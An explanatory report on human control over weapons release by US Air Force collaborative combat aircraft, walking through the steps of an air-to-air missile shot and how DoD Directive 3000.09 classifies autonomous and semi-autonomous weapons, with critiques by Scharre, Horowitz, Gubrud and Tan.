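# Human judgment over weapons release by US collaborative combat aircraft

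## Armed uncrewed wingmen and how an air-to-air shot is made

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that carries sensors and weapons alongside crewed fighters and takes orders from a human operator. The US Air Force is buying two types, one from General Atomics and one from Anduril. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists the missions the service has in mind: air-to-air combat, strikes on ground targets, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance. A CCA can fly and carry out tactical tasks without anyone steering it. The Air Force says, however, that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. Both statements appear in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, its news release about the first missile shot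 from a CCA, in July 2026.

How much that guarantees depends on the steps in a missile shot. On a crewed fighter, computers already do much of the work, and the pilot's decision is one step in a longer sequence.

### The aircraft and the program

General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, which it calls Vengeance, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A, or Fury. The "Y" marks a prototype, and the production aircraft are designated FQ-42 and FQ-44. General Atomics developed its aircraft from the XQ-67A, an experimental drone designed more for endurance than for speed and agility. Blue Force Technologies, a small firm that Anduril bought in 2023, originally developed Fury as a mock enemy for training fighter pilots. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A that October.

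The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A have both now fired the AIM-120, the standard US radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a "digital target", an aircraft that exists only as data. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, explains that the YFQ-42A can carry the missile inside a weapons bay, which helps keep its radar signature small, while the YFQ-44A carries all its weapons under its wings. Rogoway adds that a lot about each design is still unknown to the public.

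In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both types into production as "Increment 1", the first generation of the program. It buys the software separately. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the service's fighter purchases, told a 2026 conference panel that two kinds of software fly a CCA. Flight autonomy is the safety-critical code that keeps the aircraft flying, and the aircraft's builder ties it closely to the airframe. Mission autonomy directs the aircraft as a weapon system by carrying out tactics and tasks, and the Air Force wants to be able to update or replace it without changing the flight controls. Six companies hold contracts for mission autonomy, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI)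 are competing in two six-month rounds, and the service plans to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force is therefore still selecting the software that will handle most of the steps described below, and that software may change several times over an airframe's life.

At the June awards, the Air Force spoke of more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that by September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032. The figure of 1,000 dates from 2023 and assumed two CCAs for each of roughly 500 advanced crewed fighters. The actual ratio is secret, but Air Force leaders have suggested anything from two to five per fighter. In January 2025, General Joseph Kunkel said that the useful number was turning out "bigger than we thought" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Now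 CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'*). The chief executive of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, said the same day that a pilot could already control up to eight drones from that aircraft, though a demonstration of control does not show that a squadron could do this routinely.

Low cost explains much of the interest in CCAs. Helfrich said in June that the aircraft had met the goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A. *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) gives the F-35A's price as around $83 million, so a CCA should cost less than about $28 million. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to start buying CCAs and another $150 million for advance procurement, according to *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026). A crash in the California desert grounded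 the YFQ-42A for a month in spring 2026. Both types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, and the Air Force aims to have an operational force by the end of the decade.

### The eight steps of a missile shot

The AIM-120 can hit an aircraft that is much too far away for the pilot to see. The target appears as a symbol on a display, and everything the pilot knows about it comes through sensors and software. The US military usually divides an attack into six phases (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). Dividing it into eight steps (detect, track, identify, select, authorize, release, guide, assess) makes it easier to see where humans make decisions.

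Detection on a modern fighter is automatic. The radar steers its beam electronically across a volume of sky, and a processor discards echoes from the ground and the weather. Other receivers detect enemy radar emissions, and on some jets an infrared sensor detects heat. The pilot chooses where and how to search but takes no part in individual detections. A CCA can put another sensor where a commander might not want to send a person. It can fly ahead with its radar on while the crewed jet follows with its own radar off.

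Software then combines successive detections into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and direction. On the F-35, further software merges tracks from the jet's own sensors with tracks that other aircraft send by data link, and the pilot sees one symbol for each object. The aircraft that shoots therefore need not be the one that found the target. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense that in the July shot, the company's software "ingested a target track" before the operator gave the order to engage. Because the target was digital, the track could only have come in as data.

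Identifying an aircraft is harder. A fighter can send a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder will answer. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one proves little, because airliners don't answer military codes and a friendly jet's transponder may be broken. Pilots combine the query with other evidence, such as the pattern of the radar echo, the type of radar the unknown aircraft is using, where it took off, and what a controller on a radar plane can tell them. Computers compare signals with stored libraries and propose an aircraft type. A person decides whether the evidence satisfies the rules of engagement, the commander's orders on when and against whom pilots may use force. A CCA may get a closer look or a different angle, but its operator sees only what the data link carries back.

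People also misidentify targets. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq flew past a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot both down, one of them with an AIM-120, killing 26 people. The pilots made every decision themselves and had a far better view of their targets than a CCA operator normally would.

The next step is to select one target, or one group, from among the tracks. Fighter computers have helped with this since the 1970s, when the F-14 could track 24 aircraft at once, rank them by threat and guide missiles to six of them. The pilot could accept or override that ranking. CCAs add a second choice, which aircraft in the team should shoot, and software can propose a pairing of shooter and target. Selection also matters a great deal in law and policy because DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons,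 classifies weapon systems by whether a person or the machine selects the target.

Authorizing an engagement means permitting the attack. For a crewed fighter, commanders give part of this permission before takeoff by setting the rules of engagement, and a controller may add a clearance during the flight. The pilot gives the final authorization and normally fires within seconds, so the two steps look like one act from outside. With a CCA, the operator sends permission over a data link, and the aircraft, which may be many miles away, acts on it. The duration and scope of the permission, which hardly matter in a cockpit, then become important. An operator might authorize an attack on one aircraft for the next ten seconds, or on any member of an enemy flight for the next ten minutes.

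Even in a crewed jet, a computer carries out the missile launch once the pilot consents. The fire-control computer uses range, speed and altitude to calculate whether the missile could reach the target, and displays the result. With the weapons already switched to "arm", the pilot consents by pressing a button. The computer then loads the target's position and velocity into the missile, opens the bay doors if there are any, and releases the missile.

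A CCA runs the same sequence without a pilot aboard to press the release button. General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's largest weapons programs, said in the U.S. Air Force release on the July shot that the tests show these aircraft can run the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". That is consistent with the promise in the same release if a human decides first and the aircraft handles only the mechanics and timing. It is harder to reconcile with that promise if the parameters are wide, and White gave no limits for them.

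After launch, the AIM-120 is guided in stages. It first flies by its own inertial navigation toward the point where it should meet the target. If the target is 60 kilometers away and approaching at 300 meters a second, and the missile averages 1,000 meters a second, they close at 1,300 meters a second and meet after about 46 seconds. In that time the target covers nearly 14 kilometers. If the target turns, the first prediction is soon useless, so the launching aircraft sends corrections by data link, using data from its own radar or another aircraft's. Near the end, the missile switches on a small radar in its nose and homes on the echo. A proximity fuze sets off the warhead when the missile passes close enough to the target.

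Once the missile's radar locks on, the missile needs no help from the shooter, which can turn away. If the corrections stop too early, the missile flies on to the last predicted point, searches there by itself, and may lock onto a different aircraft nearby. The same is true of a missile fired from a crewed F-22. A CCA could change which aircraft stays behind to send the corrections, since the uncrewed jet can keep its radar pointed at the enemy while the crewed one leaves.

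The last step is assessment. The pilot watches for the track to slow, fall or vanish, although a track can also vanish because the target has dived behind a hill. The pilot then decides whether to fire again. With a CCA, unlike a crewed aircraft, someone must have decided beforehand whether permission for the first missile also covers a second.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about armed machines often use three phrases to describe the human's role. A human is *in the loop* when the machine stops and waits for a person to act. A human is *on the loop* when the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine proceeds and nobody can intervene, or can't do so in time.

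People often apply these phrases to whole weapons, which causes confusion because one aircraft can fit all three in a single flight. When a CCA works as the Air Force describes, its radar detects and tracks without human approval, and no person could review each echo. While the aircraft holds formation or flies to a patrol area, its operator monitors it and can redirect it, so the operator is on the loop. It may not fire until the operator gives the order, so the operator is in the loop at authorization. In the last seconds of the missile's flight, everyone is out of the loop. A piloted F-22 would get nearly the same labels for detection, authorization and the end of the missile's flight. An argument over whether a CCA "has a human in the loop" therefore can't be settled until the people arguing say which step they mean.

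The phrases also leave out how good the human's decision is. A pilot is "in the loop" whether they spend a minute weighing the evidence on an unknown aircraft or tap "approve" two seconds after the software proposes a target.

### Who the operator is

For older drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, the operator is a pilot in a ground station who controls the aircraft directly. In a 2026 briefing, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which manages the purchase of the service's aircraft, contrasted this with CCAs. Controllers give a CCA "intent-based commands" and monitor it, and teams with CCAs are "battle managed" rather than flown. The briefing also divides control of one aircraft among several controllers by role, and allows tactical command from more than one kind of platform. "The human operator" in the Air Force's promise may therefore be several people in turn during one mission.

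A fighter pilot is the obvious candidate to direct a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight, the first time a crewed fighter had controlled a CCA (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot issued high-level directives to a single CCA, and its software turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. A year earlier, another F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone standing in for a CCA, in a mock mission (TWZ, *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*). The F-22 will be the first fighter to work with CCAs, and the Air Force is also considering the F-16, the F-35A and two versions of the F-15.

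The information these pilots will see when they authorize a shot is not yet settled. Officers on the panel that Cantwell covered said that pilots first asked for the most information and the finest control they could get. After many repetitions, mostly in simulators, they wanted less data, which reduced their mental load. But a pilot who has come to trust the software will then see less of the information behind its proposals.

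An operator can also sit on the ground. DefenseScoop's *Air Force begins testing mission autonomy package for CCA prototypes* reports that a ground operator sent commands directly to the YFQ-42A in an early test of its mission autonomy software. Such an operator doesn't have to fly a jet or face enemy fire, but depends on a longer chain of radio or satellite links. A crew aboard a larger aircraft falls between a fighter pilot and a ground operator. In Australia in 2025, an operator on an E-7A Wedgetail radar plane directed MQ-28 Ghost Bats, the country's counterpart to the CCA. A radar plane has room for people whose only task is to manage the uncrewed jets, and it can stay farther from the fight than a fighter can.

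## How the directive sorts weapons by who selects the target

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update it again, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) recounts. By early December the Pentagon had published no new text, so the 2023 version still applies. It covers armed aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, and the guided missiles they fire, but not unarmed platforms. A CCA therefore comes under it only because it carries weapons.

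The directive sorts weapon systems into categories. According to Lawfare, the category determines whether a system needs an extra review by senior officials before anyone can develop it. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote it, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", and called the new version "not a major policy change". He recalled in War on the Rocks in 2025 that many people inside the Pentagon had believed the 2012 text prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

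### The definitions

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The two kinds differ in who selects the target, though either may fly to it and attack it without help.

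An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator's ability to veto an attack doesn't make the weapon semi-autonomous. If a CCA picked out an enemy jet, showed the pilot a ten-second countdown and fired because the pilot did nothing, it would still be an autonomous weapon system under the directive.

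Armed forces have used supervised systems of this kind for decades, mainly against missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing them. American examples include the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls the usual "select and engage" definition broad because it covers mundane equipment as well as futuristic machines. The glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous weapons", the most common phrase in public argument. Horowitz complained in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody knows what people mean by it.

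A weapon's category also depends on what counts as target selection, which the directive defines as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". It defines a specific target group as "a discrete group of potential targets" and gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as the first example. A general class of targets does not count, and neither does a type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft".

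The definition of a group is new in the 2023 text. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that leaving the phrase undefined had caused considerable confusion. He calls the definition the most significant clarification in the document because it settles how much freedom a weapon can have and still count as semi-autonomous.

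These labels apply to a whole weapon system. Scharre and Horowitz use that term to include the launching aircraft, its sensors, the targeting process and the communications links, as well as the missile. So the same AIM-120 can be part of a semi-autonomous system when an F-22 pilot picks its target and part of an autonomous one when an uncrewed jet picks it.

### What a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself

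The directive lists functions that a machine can perform without becoming autonomous, provided the operator keeps control over selecting individual targets and specific target groups. The machine can acquire, track and identify potential targets and point them out to the operator. It can also rank the targets the operator has selected, choose when to fire, and guide the missile in the final seconds. A CCA could therefore automate nearly every step of a missile shot and remain semi-autonomous, as long as a person selected the targets.

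Fighter pilots already work this way when they fire at an aircraft too distant to see. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a missile that locks on only after launch carries no data identifying a particular enemy aircraft, so its seeker looks for anything that fits its parameters. The pilot therefore fires at a time and in a direction that should leave only the intended target in the seeker's view. The directive classifies these missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow tactics and procedures designed to achieve this.

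The Air Force says that a human will make every decision to release a weapon from a CCA. The directive's semi-autonomous category is looser, because it depends on who selected the target and allows the machine to determine when to fire. An aircraft would be semi-autonomous if it received a target from its pilot, flew on for five minutes and launched a missile when its software calculated the best chance of a hit. Whether a human had "decided to release" that missile would depend on how one reads the Air Force's promise.

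The 2023 definitions also blur the distinction between identifying a target and deciding to attack it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as "the determination" that a target is to be engaged, which describes a decision. The 2023 text calls it "the identification" of a target "for engagement", but also lists identifying potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous machine may do. The two passages are compatible only if identifying a target "for engagement" means choosing it for attack. Software may then work out that a radar track is an enemy fighter, but a person must choose that fighter as a target to attack.

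### Four orders to a CCA

Suppose a pilot in an F-22 is directing one CCA armed with two AIM-120s, and the CCA's software can carry out any order the pilot gives. The classifications below follow from the directive's wording. The Pentagon has not published a ruling on orders like these.

If the pilot orders **"shoot that aircraft"** by touching one symbol on the display, the weapon is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected an individual target. It remains semi-autonomous if the CCA plans its own approach and times its own shot. Doubt arises only if the CCA loses the target. For example, the enemy jet might fly behind a mountain, and 40 seconds later an aircraft comes out on the other side. Software must then determine whether it is the same aircraft. If the software is wrong, the CCA attacks something that nobody selected, yet the system still meets the definition because it was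 "intended" to attack only selected targets.

**"Shoot that flight of four."** This order is also semi-autonomous, and it is almost the same as the glossary's example. The CCA may decide which of the four to attack first, because the directive permits it to rank selected targets. If it has two missiles, it will in effect decide which two aircraft to attack, but the human has still selected every aircraft it might shoot. The order doesn't cover a fifth jet that joins the formation later, because the group was discrete when the pilot chose it. The semi-autonomous classification becomes arguable if the four split up and the CCA has to work out which aircraft belonged to the flight.

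An order to **"shoot any fighter of this type"** makes the CCA autonomous, because the pilot has only described a target and the CCA picks the individual aircraft that fit the description. The directive states explicitly that a model of aircraft is not a specific target group. If the display shows only two fighters of that type and the software can attack only those two tracks, the order is a loosely worded version of "shoot those two". But if a third could fly into range and become a target, the CCA is still choosing its targets, even if the display showed only two when the pilot gave the order. The word "discrete" suggests a practical test of whether someone could have written down the list of targets at that moment.

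**"Shoot anything hostile in this box for 20 minutes."** This is autonomous, more clearly than the order by type, because the pilot sets a place, a time and a criterion, and the CCA finds the targets that meet them. "Hostile" is harder to apply than a model of aircraft because it can depend on behavior and the rules of engagement as well as a radar signature. If the pilot can watch and cancel each attack, the system is operator-supervised but still autonomous.

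Limits on area and time don't change that classification, because the directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to complete engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. Scharre reads this as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

How to classify an order to attack anything in a very small area is still debatable. An AIM-120 that locks on after launch also searches an area and attacks what it finds. The directive treats it as semi-autonomous because the area is small and the search is short, so the only aircraft inside should be the one the pilot chose. An order to shoot whatever is within two kilometers of a given point during the next ten seconds, when the pilot can see a single enemy there, is close to the same thing. Somewhere between ten seconds and 20 minutes, the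 human begins selecting an area to search rather than a target, but the directive gives no figure for distance or time.

Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars to show how much range and flight time matter. The American HARM missile has a range of about 90 kilometers and flies at more than 1,200 kilometers an hour, so it is in the air for roughly four and a half minutes. A crew will probably waste it unless they fire it at a radar they already know about. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that dives into its target, can fly 500 kilometers at 185 kilometers an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to look for a radar that nobody had located at launch. Scharre and Horowitz class the HARM as a homing weapon aimed by a human and the Harpy as one that selects its own targets, even though the Harpy's sensor and algorithm need not be any more sophisticated.

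In this respect a CCA is much more like the Harpy. At 800 kilometers an hour it would cover about 270 kilometers in 20 minutes, and it can bring its missiles home if it finds nothing. A homing missile's flight is so short that the shooter must choose a target before firing. A CCA has no such physical limit, so the pilot chooses the target only if the software and orders require it.

Losing the radio link changes none of the four classifications. If the pilot selects a flight of four and the link then fails, the CCA may still attack those aircraft as a semi-autonomous system. For uncrewed platforms, the Department of Defense's 2012 text required designers to ensure that, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous system would not select and engage targets that an authorized human operator had not already selected. The 2023 text only implies this limit, by defining a semi-autonomous system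 as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Engineers therefore no longer have an explicit design requirement for lost communications, when they would most need one.

### Aircraft with both modes, and the word "intended"

If the same CCA accepts all four orders, it counts as an autonomous weapon system, even if its pilots only ever give the first two. The directive says autonomous weapon systems include those "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". A system counts as semi-autonomous for approval purposes only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. Scharre notes that this wording was new in 2023 and gives Aegis and Patriot as examples of systems that operate at several levels of autonomy.

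The rule makes sense because a squadron can change an aircraft's mode by flipping a switch. If officials classified the aircraft by its everyday use, the squadron could fly it for years as semi-autonomous and then turn on its autonomous mode in the first hour of a war, when nobody had time to review that mode.

Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, criticized the definitions on this ground before the 2023 revision. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, he pointed out that one gun system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells could be semi-autonomous, supervised or autonomous, depending on how its crew used it. He concluded that categories based only on human involvement were too imprecise. The rule on mixed modes addresses part of this criticism by setting out how officials should treat such a gun when they decide on approval, but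 it doesn't settle which category the gun is in at a given time.

The directive also defines an autonomous system by its capability, as one that "can" select and engage targets, but a semi-autonomous system by its purpose, as one that "is intended" to engage only what an operator selected. Read literally, both definitions would cover a CCA whose software could choose targets but whose users had firm orders never to let it.

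The directive's approval rules resolve the conflict by sorting weapons by their intended use. Officials using its flow chart must decide whether the system is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz suggested putting "intended" into both definitions, so that an autonomous weapon would be one intended to attack targets that no human had specifically chosen, but the Pentagon kept "can" in its definition of an autonomous weapon.

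A definition based on capability alone would make almost every homing missile autonomous, because they could hit something nobody chose if a crew fired them carelessly. A focus on purpose avoids this, but it also means that identical software can count as either semi-autonomous or autonomous. A routine that attacks track number 7 works the same way whether the number came from a pilot or from another routine that sorts tracks into friendly and hostile. Engineers might need to change only the source of that number to turn a semi-autonomous CCA into an autonomous one.

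In July 2026, Noah Tan wrote in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some existing weapons can operate fully autonomously but that militaries field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". His main example is the Altius, a family of drones from Anduril, which also builds the YFQ-44A. The Altius can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones, and Anduril has marketed it as a weapon that an operator only supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each attack. Tan concludes that procedure and design together make a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

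The directive backs doctrine with duties for the commanders who run US operations. They must use each system in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, and they may not modify it or use it beyond the exempt categories without specific approval. These duties restrain a commander who respects the rules, but they do less to reassure an outsider, who can't tell which category a CCA belongs to by watching it fly or even by reading a list of its capabilities.

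### Gubrud's objection

Mark Gubrud (2015), a physicist who campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the 2012 version of the directive classes as semi-autonomous some weapons that choose their targets in practice. He observed that a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one except target selection. Because an operator can select the target before the weapon starts looking for it, the military can send the weapon on what he called "a hunting mission".

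The classification therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target, which Gubrud thought the 2012 definition did not make clear. He asked whether an operator could specify the target by type, location or behavior, and whether it counted as selection if the machine reported some targets and a person answered "Go". He worried that the answers would become more permissive as the technology improved.

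Gubrud's chief example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin was then about to produce. In the company's video, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks one target from among the nearby vessels and plans its final approach, all without contact with a human. Gubrud asked Pentagon officials in 2013 whether this made it an autonomous weapon and got no answer. A *New York Times* reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

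Gubrud argues that such a missile makes a decision in the ordinary engineering sense. As it nears an unknown ship, it compares radar and infrared signals with a database, calculates a score for how well they match, and attacks if the score passes a threshold. The threshold must be below complete certainty, or the missile would never attack. The missile therefore decides that a particular object is the ship a human chose in the abstract.

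Gubrud proposed instead to call any system autonomous once it operates without further human intervention. If it does what its users wanted, he wrote, that only means "it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". On this view, a CCA becomes autonomous as soon as the pilot stops intervening, even if the order was "shoot that aircraft". The same is true of an AIM-120 fired from a crewed fighter. Gubrud accepted that his definition would make many existing missiles autonomous and suggested that a treaty could list the ones to exempt.

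Scharre and Horowitz had already answered a version of this argument. They wrote that if homing on a target counts as selecting it, then autonomous weapons have existed since the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which steered toward the noise of a ship's propellers, and the current debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". They think the human's decision is what matters. A submarine captain who fired a Wren had a particular ship in mind, whereas a person who launches a Harpy knows only that it will attack some radar somewhere in a wide area. Gubrud replied that the concern is about the future, and that the anti-ship missile gives an early indication of it.

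The 2023 definition of a specific target group strengthens the case for the semi-autonomous category. It settles one of Gubrud's questions by ruling out selection of targets by type. Orders to attack any tank, any ship of a given class or any fighter of a given model now plainly fall outside the category, and those are the hunting missions that most worried critics. Gubrud's own definition would distinguish less well between levels of human control. It would put "shoot that aircraft" and "shoot anything hostile in this box" under one label, although the pilot decides far more in the first case.

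His point about matching still holds after the revision, however. The glossary covers what the human chooses, but not how sure the machine must be that it has found that target. The general duty to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" applies, but it has no numerical threshold. One of Gubrud's lesser-known proposals would address this for a CCA by requiring an accountable operator to take deliberate action whenever a system had to interpret sensor data as a previously selected target. The decision and the data behind it would be kept in an encrypted record. Under that rule, when the CCA saw a jet emerge from behind the mountain, the pilot would have to confirm that it was the selected target.

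### How tightly a group must hold together

Tan accepts the basic structure of the definitions but wants the Pentagon to tighten them. He takes the glossary's examples (a particular flight, formation or flotilla) to suggest that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad a target group for a semi-autonomous weapon. The text does not specify how closely bound a group must be, or for how long.

Tan illustrates this with tanks. Aerial reconnaissance detects a particular enemy tank formation, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. The formation looks like a specific target group, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks that letting the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the drones stayed inside the area their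 commander had set. If they then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

The problem arises much sooner with aircraft. Two jets that turn away from each other at 300 meters a second are 36 kilometers apart after one minute. If the CCA or another sensor has tracked all four aircraft in a flight continuously, each is still one that the pilot selected, wherever it has gone. If the tracks have broken, the software is searching for aircraft that resemble the ones it lost. The order is then close to "shoot any fighter of this type", and the directive classes a weapon that carries out such an order as autonomous.

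The directive's requirement on time and area provides a partial answer. A system that can't complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended must break off or get further input from the operator. A pilot who chose a tight formation of four probably didn't intend a search for stragglers across 100 kilometers, so the CCA should request further input. But software can't detect intentions the pilot hasn't stated, so someone has to turn them into settings beforehand, such as how many seconds a selection lasts after the radar loses the target. The directive leaves those settings to the people who design and use each system.

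Tan also worries that the selecting may happen outside the weapon. He expects weapons to become parts of a network in which software elsewhere analyzes data and proposes attacks, and he doubts that definitions centered on the weapon system will be adequate for such networks. CSIS argues for treating the software that runs the targeting process as a weapon system in its own right. With CCAs, a program on the crewed fighter or a radar plane could compile a list of targets and send it to an uncrewed jet that attacks only those targets.

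Such a list would make the jet semi-autonomous only if a person had chosen the targets. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that the Pentagon changed the definition of an autonomous weapon when it replaced "human operator" with "operator" in 2023. The new wording does not let a program fill the role, as Scharre observes, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person". Under the definitions, a pilot who approved a list of 12 targets with one tap would have selected all 12. Whether one tap is enough falls under a separate requirement that every system allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

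## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires every weapon system it covers, semi-autonomous or autonomous, to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A CCA must therefore meet this requirement whichever category it belongs to. The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "failure", but not "appropriate", "judgment" or "use of force". Some readers conclude that a commander satisfies the requirement by sending a tested weapon on a lawful mission. Others think it ought to mean that a person weighs each attack, with enough time and information to refuse it.

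### From the 2012 text to the UN talks

The phrase dates from 2012, and the Pentagon kept it unchanged when it updated the directive in 2023. The new text does not explain the phrase, as the Arms Control Association noted, although an official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the update "a clarification". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the failure to clarify the phrase a missed opportunity.

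Before some autonomous weapons enter formal development, senior officials must verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment. In 2023 the Department of Defense added that the design must allow this "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Planning comes before takeoff, so the addition suggests that people can exercise at least part of that judgment before the aircraft takes off.

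The US government had explained the phrase at more length in August 2018, for the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and functions of the same weapon.

The appropriate level is sometimes low. The United States cited defensive systems such as the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships and can hit an incoming missile much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. It also expected a low level to be appropriate more often as engineers improved autonomous functions. The level the Pentagon considers appropriate can therefore fall over time without any change to the directive.

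### Why "judgment" and not "control"

The United States distinguishes control, which is about operating the weapon, from judgment, which is about deciding to use force. It said that an operator could have meaningful control over every part of a weapon but exercise "little, if any, judgment" if they were "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends. Automation can improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which leaves the operator more time to understand the situation. Machines can also serve human intentions by taking control away. For example, an Air Force system prevents crashes by taking over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then returning control to the pilot.

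The choice of word was also a position in a diplomatic argument. Many participants in the Geneva talks wanted a standard of "meaningful human control", a phrase the British advocacy group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Before the April 2018 session, the coalition Stop Killer Robots (2018) urged states to define autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and apply force to targets without such control. Stop Killer Robots (2018) later reported that virtually every state that spoke at the session stressed human control, but that they disagreed about whether to call it meaningful, appropriate, necessary or something else.

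The United States replied that countries meant different things by "control", and that controls vary so much between weapons that lessons about one may not apply to another. It added that the law of war aims to protect civilians and has never treated control as an end in itself. Horowitz (2025) gives a more practical reason in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many of today's precision-guided weapons have, let alone unguided ones.

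Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch thought that the people disputing the wording basically agreed. According to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*, she argued that "control", "judgment" and "intervention" all express a need for people to make meaningful decisions, for example when distinguishing combatants from civilians.

"Judgment" and "control" are different requirements, and either can be the stricter one. A pilot who approves every proposal without thinking has control but fails the American test of judgment. After launch, control is stricter, because someone who has judged well doesn't need to stay in contact with the weapon. The published results of the CCA missile tests are mostly about control. Rogoway quotes the Air Force saying that flights before the YFQ-42A's first shot checked that the aircraft executed operator commands "precisely". That is necessary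 for a safe weapon, but it doesn't show how well the operator could judge an unknown aircraft.

### What the directive attaches to the phrase

The directive also sets more specific requirements, including that the interface between the operator and the weapon must be "readily understandable to trained operators". The 2023 text adds, as an example, that the interface should clearly indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. With a CCA, the pilot should be able to tell whether "approve" means the aircraft will fire now or whenever its software finds the best moment.

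The interface must also give feedback on the system's status. The 2012 text required this feedback to be "traceable", and the 2023 text requires it to be "transparent". A CCA pilot would presumably need to know whether the aircraft is armed, what it is attacking and whether the data link works. But a display could correctly report that the CCA is attacking track 7 without showing the evidence that led the software to classify the track as hostile. Another clause, new in 2023, requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain. Those personnel might be engineers or accident investigators who study the data weeks later, rather than the pilot.

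Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. This does not guarantee that they can call off every attack, since a pilot might be able to switch off automatic targeting but not recall a missile. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 directive incorporates, go a little further by requiring the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

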